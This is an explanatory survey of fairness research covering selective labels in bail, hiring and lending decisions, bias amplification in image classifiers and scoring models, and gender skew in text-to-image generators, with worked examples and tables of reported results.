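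Some fairness measures become meaningless when they are computed only for accepted people. One common measure is the share of qualified people in each group who are accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that among accepted people, the gap between groups on this measure is always zero, because all of them were accepted. It also proves that for two other measures, a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't guarantee a gap of zero among all applicants.

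An analyst can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in the predictions then distort the gap. When the measure is the share of qualified people in each group, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁·ε₁ − r₀·ε₀)

where r is the share of a group that the bank rejected and ε is how far the predictions overstate the share of qualified people among those it rejected. Suppose the predictions are 5 points too high in both groups, and the bank rejected 80% of one group and 50% of the other. The measured gap is then off by 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 points, even though the predictions are equally wrong for both groups.

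### Bail decisions in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, worked around part of this problem for bail decisions. They used records of more than half a million defendants in New York City. Judges had released about three quarters of these defendants before trial. The researchers' model used the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, but not race, to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court.

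Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have appeared in court. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and used the model to pick the riskiest of them to jail hypothetically, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. Because all these people had in fact been released, the researchers knew how each of them had behaved. Because cases were assigned more or less at random, the strict judges had seen similar defendants, including in ways the files didn't record. The model would have prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges did at the same jailing rate.

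A broader simulation, which also required estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, suggested that using the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

Black defendants were about 49% of all defendants but 57% of those whom judges jailed. At the same overall jailing rate, the model's ranking would have raised their share of those jailed to about 60%. The researchers then required each racial group's share of jailed defendants to match its share of all defendants. This would have removed the disparity in jailing rates, and failures to appear would still have fallen by about 23%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore didn't depend on jailing Black defendants at a higher rate, but the model reduced the racial disparity only when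 the researchers added this requirement.

This is consistent with the bias reversal theorem. Because the model learned from outcomes among released defendants, the theorem implies that it would have been no more lenient towards Black defendants if the judges had been less biased against them. The theorem doesn't cover whether the model would jail more Black defendants than the judges did.

### A hiring model that explores

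Judges who differ in leniency create variation by accident, but an organisation can also create it deliberately by occasionally selecting people whose results would be informative. Without this, a model that controls who gets selected may never receive the data that would reveal its mistakes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example of a model that accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom succeed. Retraining on these results raises the model's confidence to the maximum its design allows, but provides no data on how anyone else would have done.

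*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared the two approaches using applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters there used only résumés to choose whom to interview, and about 10% of the people they interviewed received and accepted an offer. Both models predicted this outcome and kept learning from the results of new interviews.

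The conventional model selected the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring model ranked applicants by the top of the plausible range around each estimate, which gave a bonus to those whose estimates were less certain. For example, if one applicant's chance is estimated at 20%, give or take 3 points, and another's at 18%, give or take 8, the conventional model selects the first and the exploring model selects the second, because the top of the second applicant's range is 26% and the top of the first's is 23%.

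| | Black or Hispanic share of those selected for interview | Share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models were much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but the conventional model more than halved the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Neither was instructed to increase diversity. The company had little data on applicants from under-represented groups, so the exploring model's estimates for them were less certain and it gave them larger bonuses. In a 2020 draft of the paper, Li and colleagues also tested a conventional model that received no new data. About 2% of the people it selected were Black or Hispanic, compared with 5% for the version that kept receiving new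 data.

In the 2020 results, the exploring model went on choosing more Black and Hispanic applicants than either the recruiters or the conventional model, even as the bonuses shrank. If these had been weaker applicants, it should have learned to stop choosing them. In simulations where these applicants became more likely to be hired over time, the conventional model was slow to raise its estimates because it rarely selected any of them. The drawback of exploration was that when the simulated hiring rates fell instead, the exploring model kept selecting these applicants until it had enough evidence to lower its estimates.

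The conventional model learned from outcomes among people who got an interview, and this kind of label can produce bias reversal. But reversal requires recruiters to know something useful that isn't in the data, and there is evidence that these recruiters didn't. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones. They would have done better if recruiters could spot talent that the data missed.

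The same evidence makes the hiring rates in the table more believable. Most of the applicants the models preferred were never interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated their chances from similar applicants who were. Those estimates are reasonable if recruiters weren't choosing on hidden information. The label is a more serious limit because it depends on interviewers' opinions. If interviewers were prejudiced, both models learned from that prejudice. There is some thin evidence from the small number of hires for whom the company had performance ratings. Among them, high scores from the models went with better ratings and more promotions than high scores from a model that imitated recruiters.

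### Removing two kinds of bias from loan decisions

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to select everyone for a while. An online lender in Asia did this for one month, approving every applicant for loans averaging about $450. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combined the results with 33 months of ordinary decisions, in which the lender's staff approved about 44% of 311,200 applications.

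The staff were biased in favour of women, and Hu and colleagues separated this bias into two parts. Belief-based bias was a lower initial estimate of men's creditworthiness, which staff corrected as they saw how a particular borrower repaid. Preference-based bias was a reluctance to lend to men regardless of the evidence. The researchers could tell the two apart because many people applied more than once.

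The researchers built a statistical model of how staff made decisions and used it to simulate which loans the staff would have approved without one or both biases. For applicants the real staff had turned down, they filled in repayment records from similar people in the month when the lender approved everyone. They then trained a standard credit-scoring model on each set of approved loans. The table shows how much higher the approval rate was for creditworthy women than for creditworthy men, in percentage points, when the decisions were tested on borrowers from that month.

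| Bias removed from staff decisions | Gap under staff | Gap under the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.69 | 7.49 |
| Preference-based | 6.94 | 6.20 |
| Belief-based | 5.14 | 7.43 |
| Both | 2.48 | 5.57 |

The model trained on the original decisions had a smaller gap than the staff, so it reduced their bias. Removing both biases cut the staff's gap by 7.2 points but the model's by only 1.9. Most of the model's gap therefore came from something other than staff bias. One likely source is that women on the platform generally repaid more reliably, which would give creditworthy women higher scores on average.

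The remaining effect is the opposite of what bias reversal predicts. The staff held men to a higher standard, so removing their bias should have made the model less favourable to men, but the gap between women and men narrowed. The design of the simulation probably explains this. The simulated staff decide from recorded facts and random variation, so the men they approve aren't better than their records suggest, and the model has no hidden advantage to learn.

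Removing both biases also raised expected profits, by about 6% for the staff's decisions and 4% for the model's. Once the biases were gone, staff had a smaller gap than the model among first-time applicants (2.04 points against 3.98), while the model had the smaller gap among returning borrowers (1.94 against 2.70). Hu and colleagues suggest that the lender train its staff to avoid bias, let them judge new applicants, and use the model for returning borrowers.

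## Why classifiers sometimes exaggerate the skew in their data

The lender's model showed a smaller gap between women and men than the staff whose decisions it learned from. Other models widen the gap in their data, and can do so even when every label is accurate. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which assign each case to a category, and especially from those that label photographs.

### Men and women cooking

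Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, made the first well-known measurement. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs whose labels record the activity, the person doing it and the objects involved. They kept about 60,000 images of 212 human activities and trained a model to predict all these labels together, so that a guess about one could inform the others. For each activity, they then calculated

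men's share = images with a man / (images with a man + images with a woman)

and compared the share in the training images with the share in the model's predictions for new images from the same collection.

Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. For "serving", men's share fell from 40% to 12%. For "tuning", it rose from 88% to 100%. On average, the share of whichever gender was more common in an activity rose by 5.0 percentage points. In a second collection, COCO, the average rise across 66 kinds of object that appear with people was 3.6 points. Amplification affected only 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects, but it was larger where the data were more skewed.

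The task was hard, and the model named both the activity and a participant correctly only about 24% of the time. When an image is unclear, guessing the more common gender is most likely to be right. If a model could recognise the gender of half the cooks and guessed "woman" for the rest, it would label 16.5% of cooks as men, almost exactly the share that Zhao and colleagues found. They did not test this explanation, but it shows how a model can exaggerate a skew by minimising its mistakes.

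### Which prediction is biased?

Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the COCO predictions and found that Zhao and colleagues' measure could record an increase in bias as a reduction. Men appear in 56% of the COCO images that show a person with an oven, so the measure treats ovens as a male object. But men make up 71% of the people in the collection, which means that ovens are more typical of women. The model's predictions lowered men's share of the oven images by 10 points. This exaggerated the link between women and ovens, but the measure counted it as a reduction in bias.

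The measure also fails to separate two kinds of error. Men's share of the images with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model might have predicted keyboards that weren't there in images of men, or it might have labelled women with keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky compared both kinds of prediction with the true labels. The model predicted a keyboard in 0.20% of the images of men, although 0.32% contained one, so it was not overpredicting keyboards. But it labelled the person as a man in 78% of the images with keyboards, when the true figure was 70%, so the problem was in its gender predictions.

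Their own measure keeps the two apart. To find out whether a person's group distorts the prediction of the task (such as naming an object or activity), it uses

Δ = P(model predicts the task | group) − P(task | group)

and to find out whether the task distorts the prediction of the group, it uses

Δ = P(model predicts the group | task) − P(group | task)

A positive Δ counts as amplification when a group and a task occur together more often than chance would produce, and a negative Δ counts as amplification when they occur together less often. The measure averages the results over all pairs of groups and tasks.

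Suppose 75% of the women and 25% of the men in a set of images are painting, and a model predicts painting for 85% of the women and 20% of the men. The gap between the two groups has widened by 15 points, 10 from the women and 5 from the men. The measure averages these two contributions, so it gives 7.5 points, half of the amount by which the gap widened.

Amplification can also fall in one direction while rising in the other. When Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in the images and trained new models, amplification appeared to nearly double by Zhao and colleagues' measure, from 1.0 to 1.9 points. But the influence of gender on the object predictions had fallen from 0.1 to −0.5 points, as one would hope. With the people hidden, the models relied more on objects to guess gender, and amplification in that direction rose from 2.7 to 4.9 points. A developer can eliminate this second problem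 by not predicting gender.

*DPA* (2024) proposes a measure that keeps the same two directions but trains a separate model to test how well task can be predicted from group, or group from task. Results from a single training run are weak evidence, whichever measure is used. When Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network five times each, the types ranked consistently on accuracy, but their amplification varied too much between runs to rank them.

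### Groups that are easier to recognise than classes

Photographs of people differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the cause of amplification, so Melissa Hall and colleagues at Meta created artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took standard collections of small images and randomly assigned each kind of object to a "positive" or "negative" class. They then inverted the colours of some images, making the inverted and normal images the two groups. By inverting more negative images than positive ones, they could create a correlation of any strength between group and class.

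Suppose we invert 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. If the classes are equal in size, 80% of the normal images and 20% of the inverted ones are then positive, a gap of 60 percentage points. A model that recognises every object reproduces this gap. A model that can detect only the inversion does best by calling every normal image positive and every inverted one negative. It is right 80% of the time, but the gap in its predictions is 100 points.

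Hall and colleagues found that their models amplified bias strongly early in training. The models soon became accurate on images that fitted the correlation, but remained poor on the exceptions for much longer. Amplification fell as the models learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end of training.

The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the model had to predict inversion and the object determined the group. Now the class was easier to recognise than the group, and the models reduced bias early in training. Most of that reduction disappeared as training continued.

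Another experiment used blends of two pictures, where one picture determined the class and the other determined the group. When the group picture was faint, the model's predictions were less biased than its training data. Once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, the bias in the predictions began to rise and eventually exceeded the bias in the data.

Amplification also disappeared when there was no correlation to amplify, or when the correlation was already perfect and could not increase. In one collection, models trained on perfectly correlated data showed less bias than the data, probably because they sometimes failed to detect that an image was inverted.

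These experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the correlation themselves. But they cover only image classification with two classes and two groups, and few real groups are as easy to identify as inverted images.

### Too few examples of a minority

Even if a group is easy to recognise, a model may have seen too few of its members to learn how they differ from everyone else. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. For a majority of n₁ cases and a minority of n₀ cases, out of n in total, that direction is

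(n₁/n) × (direction that helps the majority) + (n₀/n) × (direction that helps the minority)

A minority that makes up 3% of the data therefore has a weight of only 0.03.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, prove that under these conditions the best model for everyone is very close to the best model for the majority alone. Training can get near the majority's model and then progress very slowly, because the remaining error is small on average. In one image experiment, the two models' weights differed by only 0.6%, yet moving from one to the other took 469 passes through the data.

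The delay was measured as the extra training a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on the minority, compared with the time it took to reach 90% overall. On US census data, where the task was to predict high incomes, the minority was high-income women, who made up 3% of the records. The model needed 416% more training for this group, so if it took 100 passes to reach 90% overall, it took 516 to reach 90% on these women. On satellite images, where bluish pictures were also about 3% of the total, the extra training was 45%, so minorities that make up a similar share of the data can have very different delays.

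Bachoc and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the training data rather than a gap between groups. But a model that misses high-income women while recognising high-income men will usually predict a wider income gap between men and women than the records contain. Anyone who stops training when overall accuracy looks good may be stopping while the model still makes this error.

Scarce data can also bias a classifier towards one class when no minority is involved, because gradient descent then gives too much weight to weakly informative features. In simulations by Leino and colleagues with 100 to 1,000 training cases, the bias depended on the number of these features and the amount of training data. Removing the features that contributed most to this bias reduced it without making the models less accurate. Some bias remained, which their theory shows is unavoidable.

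### Scoring English learners' science answers

Wang and colleagues studied whether scarce training data affects software that scores California's eighth-grade science test. Students write short answers, which human raters score 0, 1 or 2. About 14% of the answers came from English learners, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of the English learners' answers earned the top score.

The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each to have enough top-scoring English learners for a reliable evaluation. They trained the scoring model on only 1% of the training data, to imitate a test with few answers to learn from. That sample had roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers from English learners per question.

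Their breakdown of amplification by type of error, which the earlier hiring example put into numbers, can be written as

amplification = (FP for other students − FP for English learners) + (FN for English learners − FN for other students)

FP is the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score, and FN is the share that deserve the top score but don't get it. Wang and colleagues expect both differences to be positive. The training data contains many excellent answers in the style of fluent speakers, so the model may treat that style as a sign of knowledge. It would then overrate weak answers written fluently and underrate strong answers written in other styles.

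The model widened the existing gap in top scores on all five questions by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap. The effect was small but unlikely to be due to chance. The study reports only the total increase, so it does not show how much came from overrating other students and how much from underrating English learners.

If scarcity causes the amplification, extra examples should reduce it. The researchers added 20 top-scoring English learners' answers to the training data in four ways. The table shows the average amplification across the five questions.

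| Answers added | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| Real answers | 0.90 |
| Copies of answers already in the data | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases of answers already in the data | 1.31 |
| Other students' top answers, rewritten in English learners' style | 0.67 |

Copies and paraphrases added almost no new information and did little to reduce amplification. Answers rewritten by a language model reduced it more than real answers did, but results varied so much between training runs that this ranking is uncertain. Real answers cut amplification by only about a quarter, even though they roughly doubled the number of examples on some questions and quintupled it on others. On one question, all four methods increased amplification. A shortage of examples probably explains part of the amplification, but 20 extra answers were not enough to show how much.

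### Model size, penalties and training time

Developers can't always get more data, but they choose a model's size and training time. They also often add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting every detail of its training data.

Hall and colleagues found that both very limited and very flexible models amplified bias more than those in between. Their explanation is that a small or heavily penalised model must rely on whatever is easiest to detect, which in their images was the group. A large model can also recognise the object, but it still uses the group to increase its confidence. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may accept more bias than necessary.

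Beyond a certain point, training on more images reduced amplification. But models trained on very few images also amplified the skew less, perhaps because they memorised accidental patterns and never properly learned the correlation between group and class.

Subramonian and colleagues approach the same choices mathematically, using their own definition of amplification, which compares the error gap under one shared model with the gap under separate models for each group. In their theory, each group's labels follow

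y = (weighted sum of the features) + noise

but the true weights and the amount of noise may differ between groups. A shared model must find one set of weights for both. It does so by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ has roughly the same effect as longer training.

They derive formulas for each group's expected error as the data and the model grow in proportion, and simulations closely matched the results. The outcome depends on whether the model has more adjustable parameters than training examples:

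- With more parameters than examples, the shared model generally amplified the error gap, and a weaker penalty or longer training made this worse until it levelled off.
- With fewer parameters than examples, the shared model generally narrowed the gap, and a weaker penalty or longer training narrowed it further.
- With a very strong penalty or very short training, the shared model made little difference in either case.

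Models amplified bias even when the groups were equal in size and the data contained no misleading correlations. The amplification was especially severe in large models when the number of features was close to the number of examples.

The theory also predicts cases where training one model on both groups makes their errors more similar. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. When they trained a separate model on each colour, the errors differed widely because the green labels were much worse. A shared model had similar errors on both colours, because what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones. This works only if the same rule relates inputs to correct labels in both groups.

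These findings lead to conflicting advice. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training, while the theory of Subramonian and colleagues implies that both can increase amplification when a model has more parameters than examples. The conflict is partly about definitions. Bachoc and colleagues ask how soon a model becomes accurate for a minority, but a model can become more accurate for the minority and still be less accurate for it than a separate model would be. Hall and colleagues suggest tuning the model for low amplification as well as accuracy, which avoids relying on a general rule but requires data on who belongs to which group.

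### Cut-offs

Changing how a model turns scores into decisions can matter more than any of these training choices. A cut-off can erase or widen a gap among applicants, as it did with the ten recruiters, and a classifier's choice of label can have the same effect.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give an extreme example. A company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants, and a model has only their gender to go on. Its scores are 0.49 and 0.51, which preserve the 2-point gap. With a cut-off of 0.5, it rejects every woman and accepts every man. For each person, Plecko and Bareinboim calculate

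change due to the cut-off = decision (0 or 1) − score

which is −0.49 for the women and +0.49 for the men. The final gap of 100 points therefore consists of 2 points from the data and 98 from the cut-off.

A cut-off can also widen a gap between groups that comes entirely from a difference in qualifications. Suppose a firm hires 90% of applicants with a doctorate and 10% of those without, and 60% of the men and 50% of the women have a doctorate. The firm then hires 58% of the men and 50% of the women. If it instead uses a model based only on the qualification, with a cut-off of 0.5, it hires everyone with a doctorate and nobody else. The gap grows from 8 percentage points to 10, although the total number of hires barely changes.

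Cut-offs may also explain much of the original COCO result. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. They moved the cut-off to make the overall share correct, and average amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction, which adjusts the predictions to keep each object's gender ratio close to that in the training data, had reduced amplification only to 2.1 points. This comparison uses the older measure, though, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, as they could in the oven example.

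*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a logistic regression amplified the skew in its training data, which was the data behind the COMPAS reoffending scores. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to be in the high-risk category in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The cut-off is a likely cause, since logistic regression tends to preserve the gap in average scores. The paper argues that COMPAS itself probably amplifies bias by at least as much, because simple models like this one predict reoffending better than COMPAS does. That doesn't follow, because a less accurate score need not have a wider gap. The claim also conflicts with Wang and Russakovsky's finding of almost no amplification in the COMPAS scores, though they used a different measure.

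When a cut-off widens a gap, it also raises the legal question of how much of that gap business necessity can justify. Plecko and Bareinboim point out that a court could allow decisions to reflect only the difference that already exists in the outcome, or could also allow the difference that the cut-off adds. In the doctorate example, the first rule would permit a gap of 8 points and the second a gap of 10.

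## Whether image generators exaggerate their training data

A classifier gives its single best answer for each case, so it can turn a modest majority in the data into a much larger one in its output. An image generator can avoid this because random noise determines which of many possible images it produces for a prompt. If a quarter of the engineers in its training images are women, a quarter of the engineers it generates could be women too.

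### Stable Diffusion and its captions

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion, an early image generator, exaggerates gender imbalances in its training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, so outsiders can compare its output with its training data. The researchers wrote four prompts for each of 62 occupations, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work", and generated 500 images from each prompt, or 124,000 in all. For each occupation, they also selected 500 training images whose captions mentioned it. The researchers used software to classify the gender of the person in each image and dropped images where it was unclear.

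For each occupation and prompt, they calculated

amplification = |women's share of generated images − 50| − |women's share of training images − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those the model generated. The training images were 25 points from an even split and the generated images were 40 points from it, so the amplification was 15 points. This measure would show zero amplification if the share of women changed from 40% to 60%, so the researchers excluded occupations where the majority gender switched. Across the remaining occupations, amplification averaged 12.57 points.

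Most of this exaggeration came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions stated the person's gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of the images of male mechanics. If 20 of 100 images of mechanics show women, removing every image whose caption states gender leaves about 6 images of women and 56 of men, so women's share falls from 20% to 10%.

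The same thing happened with engineers. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images overall, but 40% in images whose captions stated gender and 10% in the rest. The prompts didn't state gender, so they resembled the second set of captions, and women were 10% of the engineers the model generated, the same share as in that set.

The same word can also refer to different kinds of people in captions and prompts. Many training captions containing the word "president" were about the heads of companies and associations, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions for each occupation most similar to the prompts. The table shows how the choice of captions changed the result.

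| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Random captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |

Using the original training captions as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points. Part of that reduction is trivial, because captions such as "female mechanic" specify the person's gender. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

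The remaining 4.35 points are hard to interpret because they depend so much on the prompt. The remainder was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", too small to distinguish from zero, but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". If the model simply exaggerated whatever it had learned, the prompts should have given more similar results, so some of the remainder probably comes from differences in wording that the matching missed. Another possible source is CLIP, a separately trained model that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts. CLIP's training data are not public, so the researchers couldn't measure its contribution.

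This explanation affects the remedy, even though it doesn't help someone who types "engineer" and gets women in 10% of the images. If the model reproduces a pattern in how people write captions, developers could rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts, which Seshadri and colleagues suggest might reduce amplification.

In a later, larger study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender and race of people throughout a collection of 400 million images. A linear formula based on what appeared together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This shows that the bias follows the data, but not that it is the same size, because a model that doubled every skew in its data would fit a straight line just as well.

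### How guidance strengthens a majority

Seshadri and colleagues tested the model without varying its guidance, a setting that pushes each image towards its prompt. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. With guidance, the model makes two predictions at every step, one using the prompt and one ignoring it, and combines them as

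guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

If w is 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. A higher w exaggerates the prompt's effect on the prediction. Users like the results because the images fit their prompts better, though they are also less varied. The default w is 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a generator from late 2025.

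The prompt "engineer" changes the likely gender of the person as well as the clothes and the background, and guidance exaggerates that too. In theory, guidance aims for

odds of a man = (odds without a prompt) × (change in the odds due to the prompt)^w

provided that all images of the same gender fit the prompt equally well. Suppose a model without a prompt draws men and women equally often, and the prompt raises the odds of a man to 3 to 1. With w = 1, a quarter of the engineers are women. With w = 2, the odds are 9 to 1 and women's share is 10%. With w = 4, it is about 1%. Real generators follow this formula only loosely, so it is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

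Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split a generator's total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at the chosen w − share at a reference w) + (share at the reference w − target share)

They call the first part guidance bias and the second model bias. The target can be the share in the training data or an even split, which they used when they tested FLUX.2 on 33 occupations. As w rose from 1 to 5, women's share varied by an average of 15.9 points per occupation. At the worst setting for each occupation, the images were on average 44.3 points from an even split, or roughly 94 people of one gender to 6 of the other. Given these two figures, the average distance must have been at least 28 points at every setting, so guidance made a large imbalance worse but did not create most of it.

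Guidance also strengthened male majorities more than female ones. The researchers compared low and high guidance on four prompts for each of 25 occupations, which they classified as mostly male or mostly female using US workforce figures.

| | SD3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male-majority jobs: how often guidance raised men's share | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Female-majority jobs: how often guidance raised women's share | 70.8% | 39.6% |
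| Male-majority jobs: average rise, where there was one | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Female-majority jobs: average rise, where there was one | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

The formula for the odds suggests why. Guidance pushes the result away from what the model draws without a prompt, which need not be an even split. Suppose 60% of the people it draws without a prompt are women, and a prompt for some occupation lowers this to 55%. Women are still the majority, but the prompt has moved the odds towards men, so guidance with w = 4 lowers women's share further, to 40%. Guidance raises women's share only if the prompt would produce more than 60% women without it.

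The measured tipping points were 61% for SD3 and 63% for FLUX.2. When Kim and colleagues shifted the prediction without a prompt towards men, the tipping points moved to 52% and 50%. The difference in amplification on either side of the tipping point fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 in SD3, but only from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2. Each model's lean towards women without a prompt therefore explains nearly all of this difference in SD3 and less than half of it in FLUX.2.

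### The number of steps and the amount of noise

Comparing a generator's output with an even split can't show whether the generator exaggerates its training data. To test this, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small diffusion models on datasets with known proportions. In one, each handwritten digit had its own background colour, which appeared in 90% of the images of that digit. In another, nearly all the young faces were women's and nearly all the old ones were men's.

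The settings used to generate images affected how much bias the same trained model showed. Weak guidance could bring the bias below the level in the data, and strong guidance raised it above. Going from few steps to many also raised the share of digits with their usual colour from below 90% to above it.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 followed the same pattern when the researchers asked for portraits of lawyers. As they increased the number of steps, men's share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. Image quality soon stopped improving, but men's share kept rising. The researchers didn't estimate how many of the lawyers in LAION are men, so the result shows that the number of steps affects the skew, but it doesn't show whether the model amplifies the skew in its training data.

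Roos and colleagues suggest that taking few steps makes the early calculations less exact, which sometimes sends an image towards a rarer result. They expected random noise added during generation to do the same, but it increased the bias. They suggest this happened because most paths lead to a common kind of image, so noise is more likely to move an image onto one of those paths than off it. These explanations can't be complete, because the number of steps mattered in the digit experiment only when the researchers added noise, but mattered in Stable Diffusion without any.

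It is therefore unclear which settings best show what a model has learned. Roos and colleagues argue for using a very large number of steps, because this comes closest to solving the model's equations exactly. Most users run far fewer steps to save time, so the images they see may be skewed differently.

### Deeper networks

Making the network deeper can also amplify bias, even without prompts or guidance. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) varied the number of encoding blocks, which compress an image into a more abstract summary. They trained the networks on images of the digits 6 and 9 in proportions from 60:40 to 90:10. Networks with two blocks roughly reproduced the 90:10 mix, while deeper ones drew the rarer digit less often than it appeared in the data. Results for the other mixes were consistent with this pattern.

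They then trained networks on photographs of celebrities and generated 10,000 faces.

| Source of the faces | Men's share |
|---|---|
| Training data | 41.7% |
| 2 blocks | 40.3% |
| 2 larger blocks | 40.9% |
| 3 blocks | 39.2% |
| 4 blocks | 37.2% |
| 5 blocks | 30.4% |
| 6 blocks | 28.9% |

The deepest network widened the skew by 12.8 points. Deeper networks also have more parameters, which might have caused the widening instead. To test this, the researchers gave a two-block network nearly as many parameters as the six-block one. Its results on the digits stayed close to those of the small two-block network.

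They explain the effect by comparing a generator to a search through memories of its training images. A more abstract summary blends neighbouring memories, and each blend tends to take on the features of its majority, as in the vote among recruiters. If each blend combined three random faces and took the gender of at least two of them, a collection with 58.3% women would produce 62.4% women. The theory fits the results, but the experiments don't test the blending directly. SD3 and FLUX.2 also use transformers, which lack these compressing blocks, so adding depth to them may not have the same effect.

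### Comparing images with the workforce

Many studies compare generated images with employment figures instead of training data, which changes how much a model appears to exaggerate bias. Women were 10% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's images and are about 16% of US engineers, so the model exaggerated the real imbalance by 6 points. It exaggerated the imbalance in its training images by 15 points, but did not exaggerate the imbalance in the training images with comparable captions.

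In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion that date from 2022 to 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. They generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations and used software to classify gender. On average, women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce by 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in SD3 Medium.

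Gupta and Brown describe these shortfalls as amplification, but in jobs that women dominate, a shortfall of women runs against the real imbalance instead of exaggerating it. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but were only 31% of those in SDXL's images, so the images reversed the real majority. For scientists, an almost even split in the workforce (48% women) became a large male majority, with women making up 1% to 18% of the images.

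The three older versions moderated the gender imbalance among pilots, while SD3 Medium exaggerated it. Women are 9% of US pilots, but they were 12% to 20% of the pilots in images from the older versions and 2% in those from SD3 Medium. The researchers ran every version at the same guidance setting, 7.5, so they can't say how the ranking would change at other settings. They checked the software that classified gender on only 50 images, where it agreed with a human reviewer on 48.

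Commercial generators show a different pattern, exaggerating the gender imbalance in male-dominated jobs without clearly doing so in female-dominated ones. In July 2025, Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 generators the same 75 prompts, 25 each for male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. In male-dominated jobs, men were 93.0% of the people in the images and 81.1% of US workers. In female-dominated jobs, they were 22.5% of the people in the images and 17.0% of workers. Contreras describes this as too few men, but the averages show slightly too many, which would moderate the imbalance, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In mixed jobs, where men are about half of workers, they were 68.3% of the people in the images.

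The averages combine generators whose results differed greatly. The table shows men's share of the images from five generators. The last column shows how much further the images were from an even gender split than the workforce was, averaged over the male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

| | Male-dominated jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Mixed jobs | Change in skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 17% | 50% | – |
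| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96% | 4% | 40% | +44% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96% | 16% | 88% | +26% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] (Black Forest Labs) | 100% | 28% | 80% | +14% |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 88% | 24% | 60% | +1% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64% | 38% | 44% | −59% |

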